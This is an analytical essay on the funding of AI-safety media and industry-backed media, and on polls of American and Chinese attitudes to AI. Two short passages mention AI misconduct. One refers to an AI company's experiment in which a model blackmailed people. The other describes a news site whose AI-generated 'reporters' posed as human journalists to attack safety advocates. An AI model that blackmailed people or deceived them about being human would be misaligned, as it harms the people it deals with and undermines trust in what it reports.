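The Future of Life Institute pays creators through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which is for people who already have an audience and will cover AI safety regularly. Since September 2026, the institute has prioritized content about the industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents from advanced AI, and the possible loss of human control. These priorities are much closer to the donors' main worry than Tarbell's are. The institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support.

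Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated what several channels cost, using grant records and figures from the creators. Abramovitch has given money to Tarbell. The table combines his estimates with accounts of the institute's spending from the Inquirer and Huxiu's Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026).

| Recipient or campaign | Amount | Source of the money |
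|---|---|---|
| Digital Media Accelerator | $100,000 a month (planned) | Future of Life Institute |
| Advertising for AI regulation in key US states | $8 million | Future of Life Institute |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million in total | Open Philanthropy ($2.8 million), FTX Future Fund ($400,000) and others |
| Robert Miles, a longtime AI-safety YouTuber | About $300,000 over three years | Long-Term Future Fund |
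| One video on the channel AI in Context | $126,000, including staff time | 80,000 Hours |

The institute's advertising budget is more than 50 times its gift to Tarbell. Not all of the advertisements are about extinction; according to Huxiu, one features a mother talking about her child's suicide. The $400,000 for Rational Animations is a documented payment from Sam Bankman-Fried's circle to a media channel. David Sacks's accusation lacked a documented payment of this kind.

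Abramovitch multiplied the minutes people spent watching by scores for the quality of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched the donor's values. The last score runs from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants, to −1, for its opposite. If a donor most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and thinks a call to pause AI is half as valuable, a video calling for a pause would score 0.5 and one calling for faster AI would score −1.

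A donor who used this method would be paying for opinions, because a persuasive video with the wrong conclusion would count against its maker. But Abramovitch calls this the most subjective of the scores and invites readers to enter their own values, so the method doesn't assume a shared message. It was also a first attempt, and one creator complained that the viewing figures for his short videos were ten times too low.

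### Training creators

Several programmes train creators without paying for particular videos. One of them, the Frame Fellowship, held its first eight-week course in early 2026, with 11 fellows. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a subject that included job losses as well as catastrophe. The fellowship's founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that they made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Fellows would therefore have had good reason to make content these groups like.

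The founder has since offered safety organisations an "Amplifier" track, in which Frame places fellows with them to "amplify your messages". One member of Frame Fellowship's second class is helping the Center for AI Safety turn its research into public posts. A related company, Explainable, had already run campaigns promoting papers by the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and the safety group Apollo Research, according to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days* (2025), a list by a member of 80,000 Hours' video team. The list also includes a WhatsApp group for YouTubers connected with effective altruism. Its discussions are not public, and creators in any field might have such a group.

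People can end up with the same message without instructions, as one camp for creators suggests. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in Berkeley for a month at Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. They had to post a video every day, but on any subject, and the organisers urged them not to feel obliged to discuss AI. One of the camp's most successful videos, with more than 6 million views, debunked misinformation about data centres' water use, which probably helped the AI industry.

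Ronny Fernandez, one of the founders, said he would encourage a fellow to argue against taking existential risk seriously. The reporter who wrote Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. The organisers had chosen the fellows, who then spent a month among people worried about extinction, so nobody needed to give them a script. Another organiser, who works for MIRI, hoped some would become famous and added, "If we ever need to call on them, then we can." That remark describes a network that could later be used for coordinated messaging. When applications for the camp opened, Marc Andreessen shared the link and wrote that the "inner party" of AI doomerism was a "grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His firm had finished an eight-week course for content creators a couple of weeks earlier.

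Creators also have commercial reasons to make frightening videos. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told an audience at Frame that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video then reached 10 million views. The same experiment appears in *The AI Doc*. Both draw on a paper that an AI company published, which explains the overlap without any arrangement between Spartz and the film-makers.

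### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

In the most troubling allegation, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a popular YouTube channel, said in September 2026 that someone had offered to pay her to tell viewers that AI would kill them. Huxiu reported that a lobbying firm, which would not identify its client, sent her a finished script that specified which papers to cite and how frightened she should look. She turned down the offer.

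If that account is right, someone tried to buy a message and hide who was paying, which is much worse than a sponsored video that names its sponsor. But the client could be a safety donor, a company that expected to profit from regulation, or someone else. Huxiu concedes that the offer left no payments to trace, and says Hossenfelder also described people paying for optimism about AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes similar campaigns on the industry's side, most of them undisclosed.

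### Sponsored videos and newsroom fellowships

The charge of coordinated messaging is much better supported for sponsored videos than for newsroom fellowships, chiefly because of who controls the words.

| | Tarbell's newsroom fellowship | Future of Life Institute's accelerator | Rational Animations' video with ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money pays for | A reporter's salary, usually for nine months | A series, a channel or a single project | One video |
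| Who controls the content | The newsroom's editors assign and edit stories | Creators make it, after the institute has chosen projects and priority topics | ControlAI's head co-wrote the script, and the group gave several rounds of feedback |
| What the audience learns | Newsrooms usually name Tarbell but not its donors | Creators must disclose the institute's support | The narrator thanks ControlAI and asks viewers to join it |

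The videos disclose their funding more clearly than the fellowships do. Viewers who finish the Rational Animations video learn which campaign group supported it and what that group wants, while readers of a Tarbell fellow's story learn the name of an intermediary and have to look up the donors. This makes the fellowships easier to suspect, even though the evidence that a funder influenced the wording is much stronger for the videos.

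## Has the money changed public opinion of AI?

The donors' money probably isn't the reason Americans are warier of AI than people in China, although David Sacks blamed it for the difference. Americans were wary before ChatGPT appeared, and people are just as wary in several countries where these donors seem to have paid for little or no journalism. The donors may have led more people to think that AI could wipe out humanity, but nobody has measured how many.

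Sacks bases his argument on one comparison. Roytburg reports that he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "in Western countries, the AI optimism is a lot lower" and called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" for America. But if optimism is low across the West, the cause may be something Western countries share.

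### The survey behind the figures

Both percentages come from a survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries that the polling company Ipsos (2024) conducted between 19 April and 3 May 2024. They became better known through Stanford University's yearly review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025), which used them to show how much optimism varies between regions.

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Americans were divided rather than overwhelmingly hostile: 39% agreed, 41% disagreed and about a fifth took neither side. The question was also about products and services, so it doesn't measure whether people think a future AI might kill everyone, which someone could believe or doubt regardless of how useful they find chatbots.

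Ipsos considers its American sample representative of adults under 75, but describes its Chinese sample as more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The true gap between the countries could therefore be smaller than 44 points, though it probably wouldn't disappear.

The table gives the answers to three of the survey's questions in nine countries.

| Country | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | AI products make me nervous | AI will improve my country's economy |
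|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 34% | 72% |
| Japan | 48% | 25% | 25% |
| Britain | 46% | 64% | 28% |
| Ireland | 45% | 67% | 31% |
| France | 41% | 49% | 29% |
| Canada | 40% | 63% | 18% |
| United States | 39% | 64% | 24% |
| Belgium | 38% | 51% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 49% | 24% |

### Are Americans unusually gloomy?

On the question Sacks cited, Americans were typical of people in rich Western countries. The Dutch and Belgians were slightly less optimistic than Americans, and the Canadians and French were within two points of them. Tarbell has supported work at *Le Monde*, so some of the donors' money has reached France, but there is no sign that the donors have paid for reporters in Dutch or Belgian newsrooms. If American propaganda had caused the gap between the United States and China, something else would have had to cause an equally large gap between the Netherlands and China.

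If the campaign Sacks described was global, and Dutch people could follow it in English, it should also have reached Singapore, where English is the main language of government and business. Ipsos's sample there leans towards educated people, who are probably more likely than others to read the international press, yet 66% of Singaporeans saw more benefits than drawbacks.

The figures for nervousness fit his argument better. The six most nervous countries in the survey were Ireland, New Zealand, Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada, which are all mainly English-speaking. Something in the English-language media may be making people anxious, and those media carried the open letters and most of the journalism that safety donors have funded. But they also carried a great deal of other AI news, and the survey can't separate their effects. Ireland, the most nervous country, was not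 an obvious target of the donors' spending.

People can lack optimism about AI without fearing it. Japanese respondents were the least nervous of any country surveyed, yet fewer than half saw more benefits than drawbacks. People also have a good reason to like a technology they expect to make them richer. Only a quarter of Japanese respondents expected AI to improve the economy, about the same share as in the United States, compared with 72% in China. That 48-point gap is as large as the one Sacks wanted to explain.

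The apparent optimism about AI in China may also reflect fear. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that because China went through huge job losses in the 1990s, outsiders may mistake fear for enthusiasm there. People may embrace a new technology because they are afraid of being left behind. Open Philanthropy has supported *Asterisk*, so Sacks might discount the article, but he would still need to explain why the Chinese figure is the natural level of enthusiasm and the American one is distorted.

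### Did opinion change when the money arrived?

Americans were near the bottom of the Ipsos table before the events that critics usually blame. In a survey that Ipsos published in January 2022, only 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks. That was ten months before ChatGPT came out, and before Tarbell chose its first fellows or either open letter appeared. The share rose to 37% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Donors had been funding AI safety since 2015, so they could have had some earlier influence, but by Weiss-Blatt's own account the extinction argument only reached the mainstream after ChatGPT.

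The finding most useful to Sacks is that optimism about AI rose less in the United States than in some other countries. According to Capstick, it rose by 4 points in the United States between 2022 and 2024, 8 in Britain and Canada, and 10 in Germany and France. A campaign concentrated in America might have limited the rise there. However, Ipsos interviews about 1,000 people in each of these countries, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Comparing changes in two countries requires four such samples, which raises the margin to about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Britain is also an awkward comparison for Sacks because it has its own active safety groups, including ControlAI.

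American worry about AI rose sharply in another series of polls, by the Pew Research Center. *Public Opinion*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 38% in 2022 to 52% a year later. Tarbell's first class had five fellows, not all of whom covered AI, so funded journalism can't have caused a 14-point national shift.

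The wider network might have contributed through the open letters of March and May 2023, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT in those months. Nervousness about AI rose by an average of 12 points between Ipsos's previous wave and 2023, with increases in every country where it could compare the two. This is consistent with ChatGPT spreading everywhere at once, but the letters also made international news, so the timing alone doesn't show how much either contributed.

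Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes "haven’t shifted much" since the jump that followed ChatGPT's arrival. Over the same period, Tarbell's recorded income grew from almost nothing to $26.0 million. This is a weaker argument against Sacks than it looks, because most of that money arrived after August 2025 and Tarbell has not spent all of it. Any effect on opinion would appear in later polls.

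Stanford HAI reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who are nervous about it rose slightly, to 52%. A campaign of fear would probably lower the first figure. According to *Asterisk*, the 2025 share seeing more benefits was below 45% in the United States and above 85% in China, so the gap that Sacks described remains.

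### Do people fear what the donors fear?

Sacks said that the money had bought warnings of "Godlike" AI. If those warnings had shaped opinion, people should worry about losing control of AI or being killed by it, and on one reading of the polls, they do. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025. In it, 53% said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was at least somewhat likely to escape human control.

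The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among potential concerns, after job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Matthew Adelstein similarly told Roytburg that most people's fears are "not the ones the billionaires talk about", and named cheating, bias and job loss instead.

These results are compatible. YouGov raised the idea of extinction and asked people if it was likely, and many said it was. Seismic asked how it compared with other worries, and it ranked lower. People can believe that an earthquake will eventually hit their city and still worry more about the rent. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so belief in a possible catastrophe doesn't seem to have put many users off.

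Privacy is another ordinary worry on which the two countries differ. In the Ipsos survey, 33% of Americans and 66% of Chinese respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Data privacy is not the donors' distinctive cause, and Americans had dealt with social media companies for years before they used a chatbot.

The comparison is limited because safety donors also fund work on ordinary harms. Tarbell gives grants for reporting on labour, and the Future of Life Institute has run ads about a child's suicide. Some worry about jobs or children could therefore come from donor-funded work. But accusing donors of causing that worry would differ from Sacks's accusation, and the worry would be harder to call propaganda because these harms are already occurring.

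### Which warnings make people act?

The most relevant experiment is *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest movements. In an earlier funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab proposed randomly assigning people to groups, giving the groups messages about different AI harms, and measuring both what people said they would do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition. The lab originally planned for about 1,600 participants in the United States and Britain and a total budget of $52,750.

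The finished study was larger but covered only Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who wants stronger AI safeguards, the lab tested 3,467 adults and registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. It combined people's willingness to act into an index:

- Environmental harm scored 100.
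- Job loss scored 58.
- Harm to relationships scored 38.
- Human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all.

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the most effective message, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People responded more to harms happening now and to harms affecting others they felt responsible for. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone, whichever harm they read about, so it doesn't show how many signed because of the risk of extinction.

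The lab wanted to help AI-safety campaigners and their funders choose better messages. Its proposal listed none of the main safety donors as funders, and it had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) found a similar result among 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential change and can't easily see themselves in a story about everyone dying. The Seismic Foundation took part in this research too, so the two findings that extinction is a weak message are not fully independent.

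Both studies are about action, but a warning can persuade people without leading them to protest. Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines about catastrophe raised people's estimates of what AI could do. It is also harder to get people to act than to get them to tell a pollster they are worried. The essay on extinction messages contrasts about 300 people at a London march by PauseAI, a group campaigning against extinction risk, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march.

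### Did the campaign fail or succeed?

Weiss-Blatt presented the Social Change Lab study as proof that the warnings had failed. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a listing of her newsletter's recent issues, gives her headline as "Study: The Public Isn’t Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". She wrote that years of extinction narratives had "failed to resonate" with the public. The headline's claim that the public isn't concerned goes further than the study, which measured willingness to act, and is hard to reconcile with the 53% in the YouGov survey.

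Her conclusion that the campaign left public opinion unchanged also contradicts Sacks, who relied on her research when he said that the same network had turned Americans against AI.

In *2024*, her review of that year for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt wrote that the movement had gone from the fringe to the mainstream and influenced Congress and the European Union. This is consistent with her other claim if the successful campaign was aimed at elites, because warnings can reach legislators without moving voters. The Inquirer's account supports this reading. According to the Inquirer, wealthy donors mostly paid to persuade elite institutions for a decade, and safety groups turned to popular video creators later. But Sacks needed to explain the answers ordinary Americans gave in 2024, and influence over elites doesn't explain them.

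In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, agrees that the extinction argument largely failed and credits "our community" with beating it back. He objects that organisations now survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and he expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment. His concern about future campaigns is reasonable, because Social Change Lab did test messages for campaigners to use. But that testing can't explain a gap that pollsters measured two years before the study came out.

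Ng also respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to those who choose a concern because it polls well. Some safety advocates would fit both descriptions. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about electricity bills because voters care more about them may say nothing false and still conceal the reason for the campaign.

One possible sign of failure is a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. According to the essay on extinction messages, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as publicity grew. By contrast, 63% of Americans told YouGov that loss of control was likely, though the two surveys covered different countries and asked about different things. The fall is so large that it may partly reflect a change in the question.

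### Other reasons for grim coverage

Frightening stories attract readers, and Weiss-Blatt herself provides some of the best evidence for this. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she quotes a 2023 post by Steve Rose of the *Guardian*, who said his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion article on the best cases. The *New York Times* conversation with Bing's chatbot was among the most-read stories in the paper's history, according to Microsoft's chief technology officer. Ian Hogarth said his *Financial Times* essay on "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared.

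These remarks are about individual popular articles, and the *Guardian* comparison involves only two. Reader demand and safety advocates can also both contribute to alarming coverage. The *Guardian*'s popular worst-case article quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky in its headline, so an advocate supplied the frightening sentence and readers responded to it.

Weiss-Blatt also asked prominent AI journalists why the coverage was so extreme. Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* said that people pay more attention to threats, and that AI differs from earlier technologies because it might act on its own. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that congratulating a company on its AI did little to hold it accountable. Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* blamed a lifetime of science fiction, while Karen Hao thought long-term worries grew out of real short-term ones. None of them mentions pressure from donors in the remarks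 she quotes. Reporters might not notice or admit such influence, but their explanations would also apply in a newsroom with no outside funding.

Weiss-Blatt draws a narrower conclusion from these interviews than Sacks would. She wants reporters to say who is giving a warning and who funds their work. This would help readers whether or not donors have changed the overall tone of the news.

Many of the warnings come from AI companies' own employees and leaders. After Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread in September 2026, Axios reported that an esoteric debate had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and investors as well as the public. CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* also covered a warning from one of his former colleagues, a senior safety researcher, according to SmarterArticles. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings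 also advertise how powerful the technology is. But the Inquirer reports that donors' grants helped train people who went on to work inside AI companies, so safety donors may have funded the early careers of some insiders now giving warnings.

People also judge AI by its local effects. According to the essay on extinction messages, more than 800 American community groups in 49 states oppose data centres, and seven in ten Americans in a May 2026 Gallup poll opposed having one near their community. Opponents mostly complain about water, noise and electricity bills. Ng argues that the public thinks data centres are much worse for the environment than they are. But that belief isn't about extinction, and residents can see a data centre being built without a foundation telling them about it.

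Warnings may also change minds less than critics and campaigners suppose. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. Reading one forecast is a much weaker influence than years of news, so the experiment doesn't rule out that warnings change opinion slowly.

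### How to separate the causes

The Future of Life Institute's advertising offers the best chance to measure what donors' money does to opinion, because the institute spent its $8 million in certain states. Pollsters could survey the same people before and after the advertisements ran, both in those states and in similar states without them. If worry rose equally everywhere, the advertisements probably weren't the cause. Researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference when about half of people are worried. That is more than four times as many as Ipsos interviews in the United States.

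For journalism, researchers could randomly assign some people to read articles by Tarbell fellows and others to read unfunded articles about the same events. Any difference in the groups' beliefs afterward would give an estimate of the effect per article, and readership figures would show how many people the articles could have reached. A single reading would miss the effect of repetition, so the experiment would need to run for months with regular reading.

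The rival explanations require different evidence. Newspapers' traffic records could show how much readers prefer grim stories, and whether outlets without donor money print as many of them. Daily polls from the week of Coxon's post would show how a warning from inside a company affects public opinion when no campaign has paid to spread it. Pollsters could measure the effect of direct experience by tracking people in towns that learn of a planned data centre, or in occupations that start using AI, and comparing them over time with similar people elsewhere. They should ask people to describe their worries about AI in their own words before offering a list, since a question that mentions extinction introduces the idea to people who might not have raised it.

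## How do AI companies and their allies fund media?

OpenAI has given American newsrooms about as much money as safety donors have given Tarbell. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, puts the company's cash grants at $25 million over the last few years, while Trace records $26.0 million for Tarbell since 2022. Tofel calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, far ahead of Microsoft and Google, and says Anthropic has not yet started funding it. He used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, and discloses that he sometimes consults for two organisations that pass on OpenAI's money.

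### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

OpenAI gave $5 million in 2023 to the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms. OpenAI has since promised it another $5 million over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. Under the first deal, the project passed money to 31 newsrooms, which built tools for fundraising, data analysis, translation and other tasks.

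The Lenfest Institute, which owns *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, runs a similar programme. Nieman Lab reports that OpenAI and Microsoft each committed $2.5 million in cash to it in 2024. Each participating newspaper gets $500,000 to hire an "AI fellow" for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Unlike Tarbell's fellows, Lenfest's work on technology. The *Inquirer* planned a chatbot that draws on its archives, and *The Seattle Times* wanted to use AI to help sell advertising.

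These grants add up to $12.5 million, half of Tofel's total. He doesn't break down the rest, though he mentions OpenAI's People First AI Fund. He leaves out several large one-off gifts. OpenAI also promised the two programmes up to $10.5 million in credits for using its models. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than that, and they encourage newsrooms to build on its products.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay for four new local Axios newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. This was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms directly, according to Nieman Lab (2025). Of all its grants, this one is most like a Tarbell fellowship because it pays for reporting, but the newsrooms cover local affairs rather than AI.

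OpenAI is therefore less able than Tarbell to choose who covers AI or which AI stories get money. But its conflict of interest is more direct, because the newsrooms it supports may have to report on it. Tom Rubin, who manages OpenAI's relations with publishers, says the partnerships serve the company's mission and show that the technology can benefit society. Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees the partnerships as marketing that may also weaken support for regulation.

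The head of the Lenfest Institute said the fellowships would help newsrooms "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". A newsroom with one of these fellows might become friendlier to AI without any pressure from OpenAI. Testing this would require comparing funded newsrooms with unfunded ones, and Tarbell's critics have not made that kind of comparison for the newsrooms it supports.

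Tofel trusts editors to resist funders but thinks bigger gifts make it more tempting to go easy on the donors. He cites Google, which he thinks largely stopped courting news organisations when it found too little gratitude and growing support for regulation. He also tells newsrooms that use an AI company's money to build AI tools to name the company, not just the intermediary. Axios meets that standard by disclosing its own deal with OpenAI at the end of its article on the renewed grant, but NBC's usual disclosure would not, because it names only Tarbell.

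### The purchase of TBPN

In spring 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show that interviews technology executives, for an undisclosed price. The show averaged about 70,000 viewers an episode and earned roughly $5 million from advertising in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. OpenAI promised TBPN editorial independence, including control over its programming and guests. But the show reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of communications, and will help with the company's marketing.

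The Decoder argues that these promises contradict each other. Some newspaper owners do stay out of editorial decisions, but that is much harder to believe when the owner puts a news programme under its head of public relations. OpenAI is also closing the show's advertising business, which was expected to bring in more than $30 million in 2026, so TBPN will depend on its owner for money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". Comparing their interviews about OpenAI before and after the sale would be a reasonable way to check.

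*Transformer* is the nearest equivalent among the safety donors' projects. It also depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, but the funder doesn't own it, and *Transformer*'s editor doesn't answer to the funder's communications staff.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has far more money than Tarbell. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, puts its size at $125 million. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, a third of what it had raised at the time, according to The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against it. When the super PAC launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would also counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

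Much of the spending has gone to elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and another network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill. He lost his race for Congress. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

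Campaign ads funded by AI super PACs don't necessarily discuss AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". This spending may help elect legislators who oppose AI rules, but it is not comparable to paying for AI journalism.

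The firmly documented funding link between OpenAI and Leading the Future is through OpenAI's president, Brockman. The company denies that it funds or directs the super PAC and says Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, reports these denials along with reasons to doubt how separate the two are. Lehane helped set up the super PAC, though he says he is not involved in running it. Nathan Leamer, who heads its sister organisation, Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text to a *Transformer* reporter, but OpenAI denied that it was one. *Transformer*'s article *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that people in AI policy believe Lehane chose one of the super PAC's two leaders. *Transformer* also has an interest here, because its main funder is on the other side of the dispute.

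### Influencers paid to talk about AI

Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, has paid for messages on social media. A marketing agency working for it approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. She reported in *Wired* in May 2026 that agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. According to Obsolete, an employee of the agency that approached Lorenz said the aim was to subtly shift public debate.

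The Tech Oversight Project (2026) says the vendors sought left-leaning influencers with audiences interested in family and lifestyle, and that the ads did not disclose who funded them. ControlAI's sponsored videos also promote a campaign group's views, but they name the sponsor.

Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, mostly without disclosing it. Their links passed through a tracking address that Model Republic traced to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays per click or sign-up. One post carried an ad disclosure and mentioned Build American AI.

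The tracking links are good evidence of payment, but they don't identify every client. Some of the promoted articles attacked "AI doomers", others criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and three urged caution about AI. Brockman is unlikely to have paid for attacks on his own company, so the campaigns probably had several clients with different aims.

### The fake news site

The most serious allegation about industry-backed media appeared in April 2026 in Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, which investigated The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous site that promised "independent reporting". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, had received an email from "Michael Chen" offering only a written interview with loaded questions. Chen said he was an Acutus reporter, but Johnston could find no such reporter.

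A detection program classified 69% of Acutus's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's publicly visible code also contained a "Generate Story Draft" button and a field for questions an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway. A Harvard professor wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, apparently without realising he had been talking to software.

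About 15% of the articles covered AI. These opposed state regulation and criticised Anthropic. One was about John Sherman, a safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus contacted clients of Sherman's video business to ask whether they would keep working with him. After an attack on Altman's home, the site accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

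Johnston connected Acutus to Leading the Future through Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Landymore called this "not a smoking gun" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. That was reasonable, since Novus has other clients and Acutus also published articles that favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates.

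Leading the Future's reply made the connection more convincing. The super PAC said that a "third-party vendor" appeared to have used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor. So a contractor for the super PAC apparently did use Acutus, but nobody has shown that the super PAC ordered the articles or knew how the site worked, and the evidence against OpenAI itself is even weaker.

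Acutus probably changed few minds. It had almost no traffic, and by August it had published nothing since the investigation, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

Obsolete reports that Lorenz and Johnston later linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts on opposite sides of the argument. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted a picture of an assault rifle and predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* links the accounts more loosely to "people connected to" the super PAC. If those people ran the second account, they were faking the kind of extreme rhetoric that the safety movement's critics complain about.

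### Who funds the accusers?

Some people who accuse safety donors have documented ties to the AI industry. Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that experts were "paid to be doomers", is the clearest case. His firm helps fund Leading the Future and once had its own online magazine, Future.com, which failed. The firm now has a "new media" team that offers its services to the start-ups the firm invests in, according to The Nation.

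Jordan Schachtel is a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks that does not reveal its donors. Model Republic found that influencers who had probably been paid were promoting Schachtel's articles. He also runs a newsletter called The Dossier, which is very probably the one that accused Tarbell of running an "AI Fear Factory". If he already had the policy job when the accusation was published, its readers would have reason to want to know. But Model Republic doesn't show that AI companies fund the group, or that anyone paid for the articles about Tarbell.

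The evidence about Nirit Weiss-Blatt is much thinner. Johnston mentions that Hynes reposted an Acutus article shared by Weiss-Blatt's account, @DrTechlash, but sharing an article is not evidence of being paid.

News organisations that investigate safety donors may also have ties to the AI industry. The *Washington Post*, which investigated payments to video creators, is a content partner of OpenAI. *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, which republished the investigation, is in the OpenAI and Microsoft programme. Neither tie shows that OpenAI influenced the investigation.

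### Does it matter that both sides do it?

The table compares the main forms of industry funding with the safety donors' support for Tarbell.

| Funding | Amount | Who controls the content | What the audience learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newsroom grants | About $25 million in cash | Newsrooms; the largest known grants pay for technology | Depends on the newsroom |
| OpenAI's purchase of TBPN | Undisclosed | The hosts, who report to OpenAI's head of communications | The ownership is public |
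| Build American AI's influencer campaign | Total unknown; offers of $5,000 a video | Agencies propose the message and creators make the video | The ads did not name the funder, according to an opponent |
| Safety donors' support for Tarbell | $26.0 million | Newsrooms, after Tarbell has helped choose reporters or subjects | Newsrooms usually name Tarbell but not its donors |

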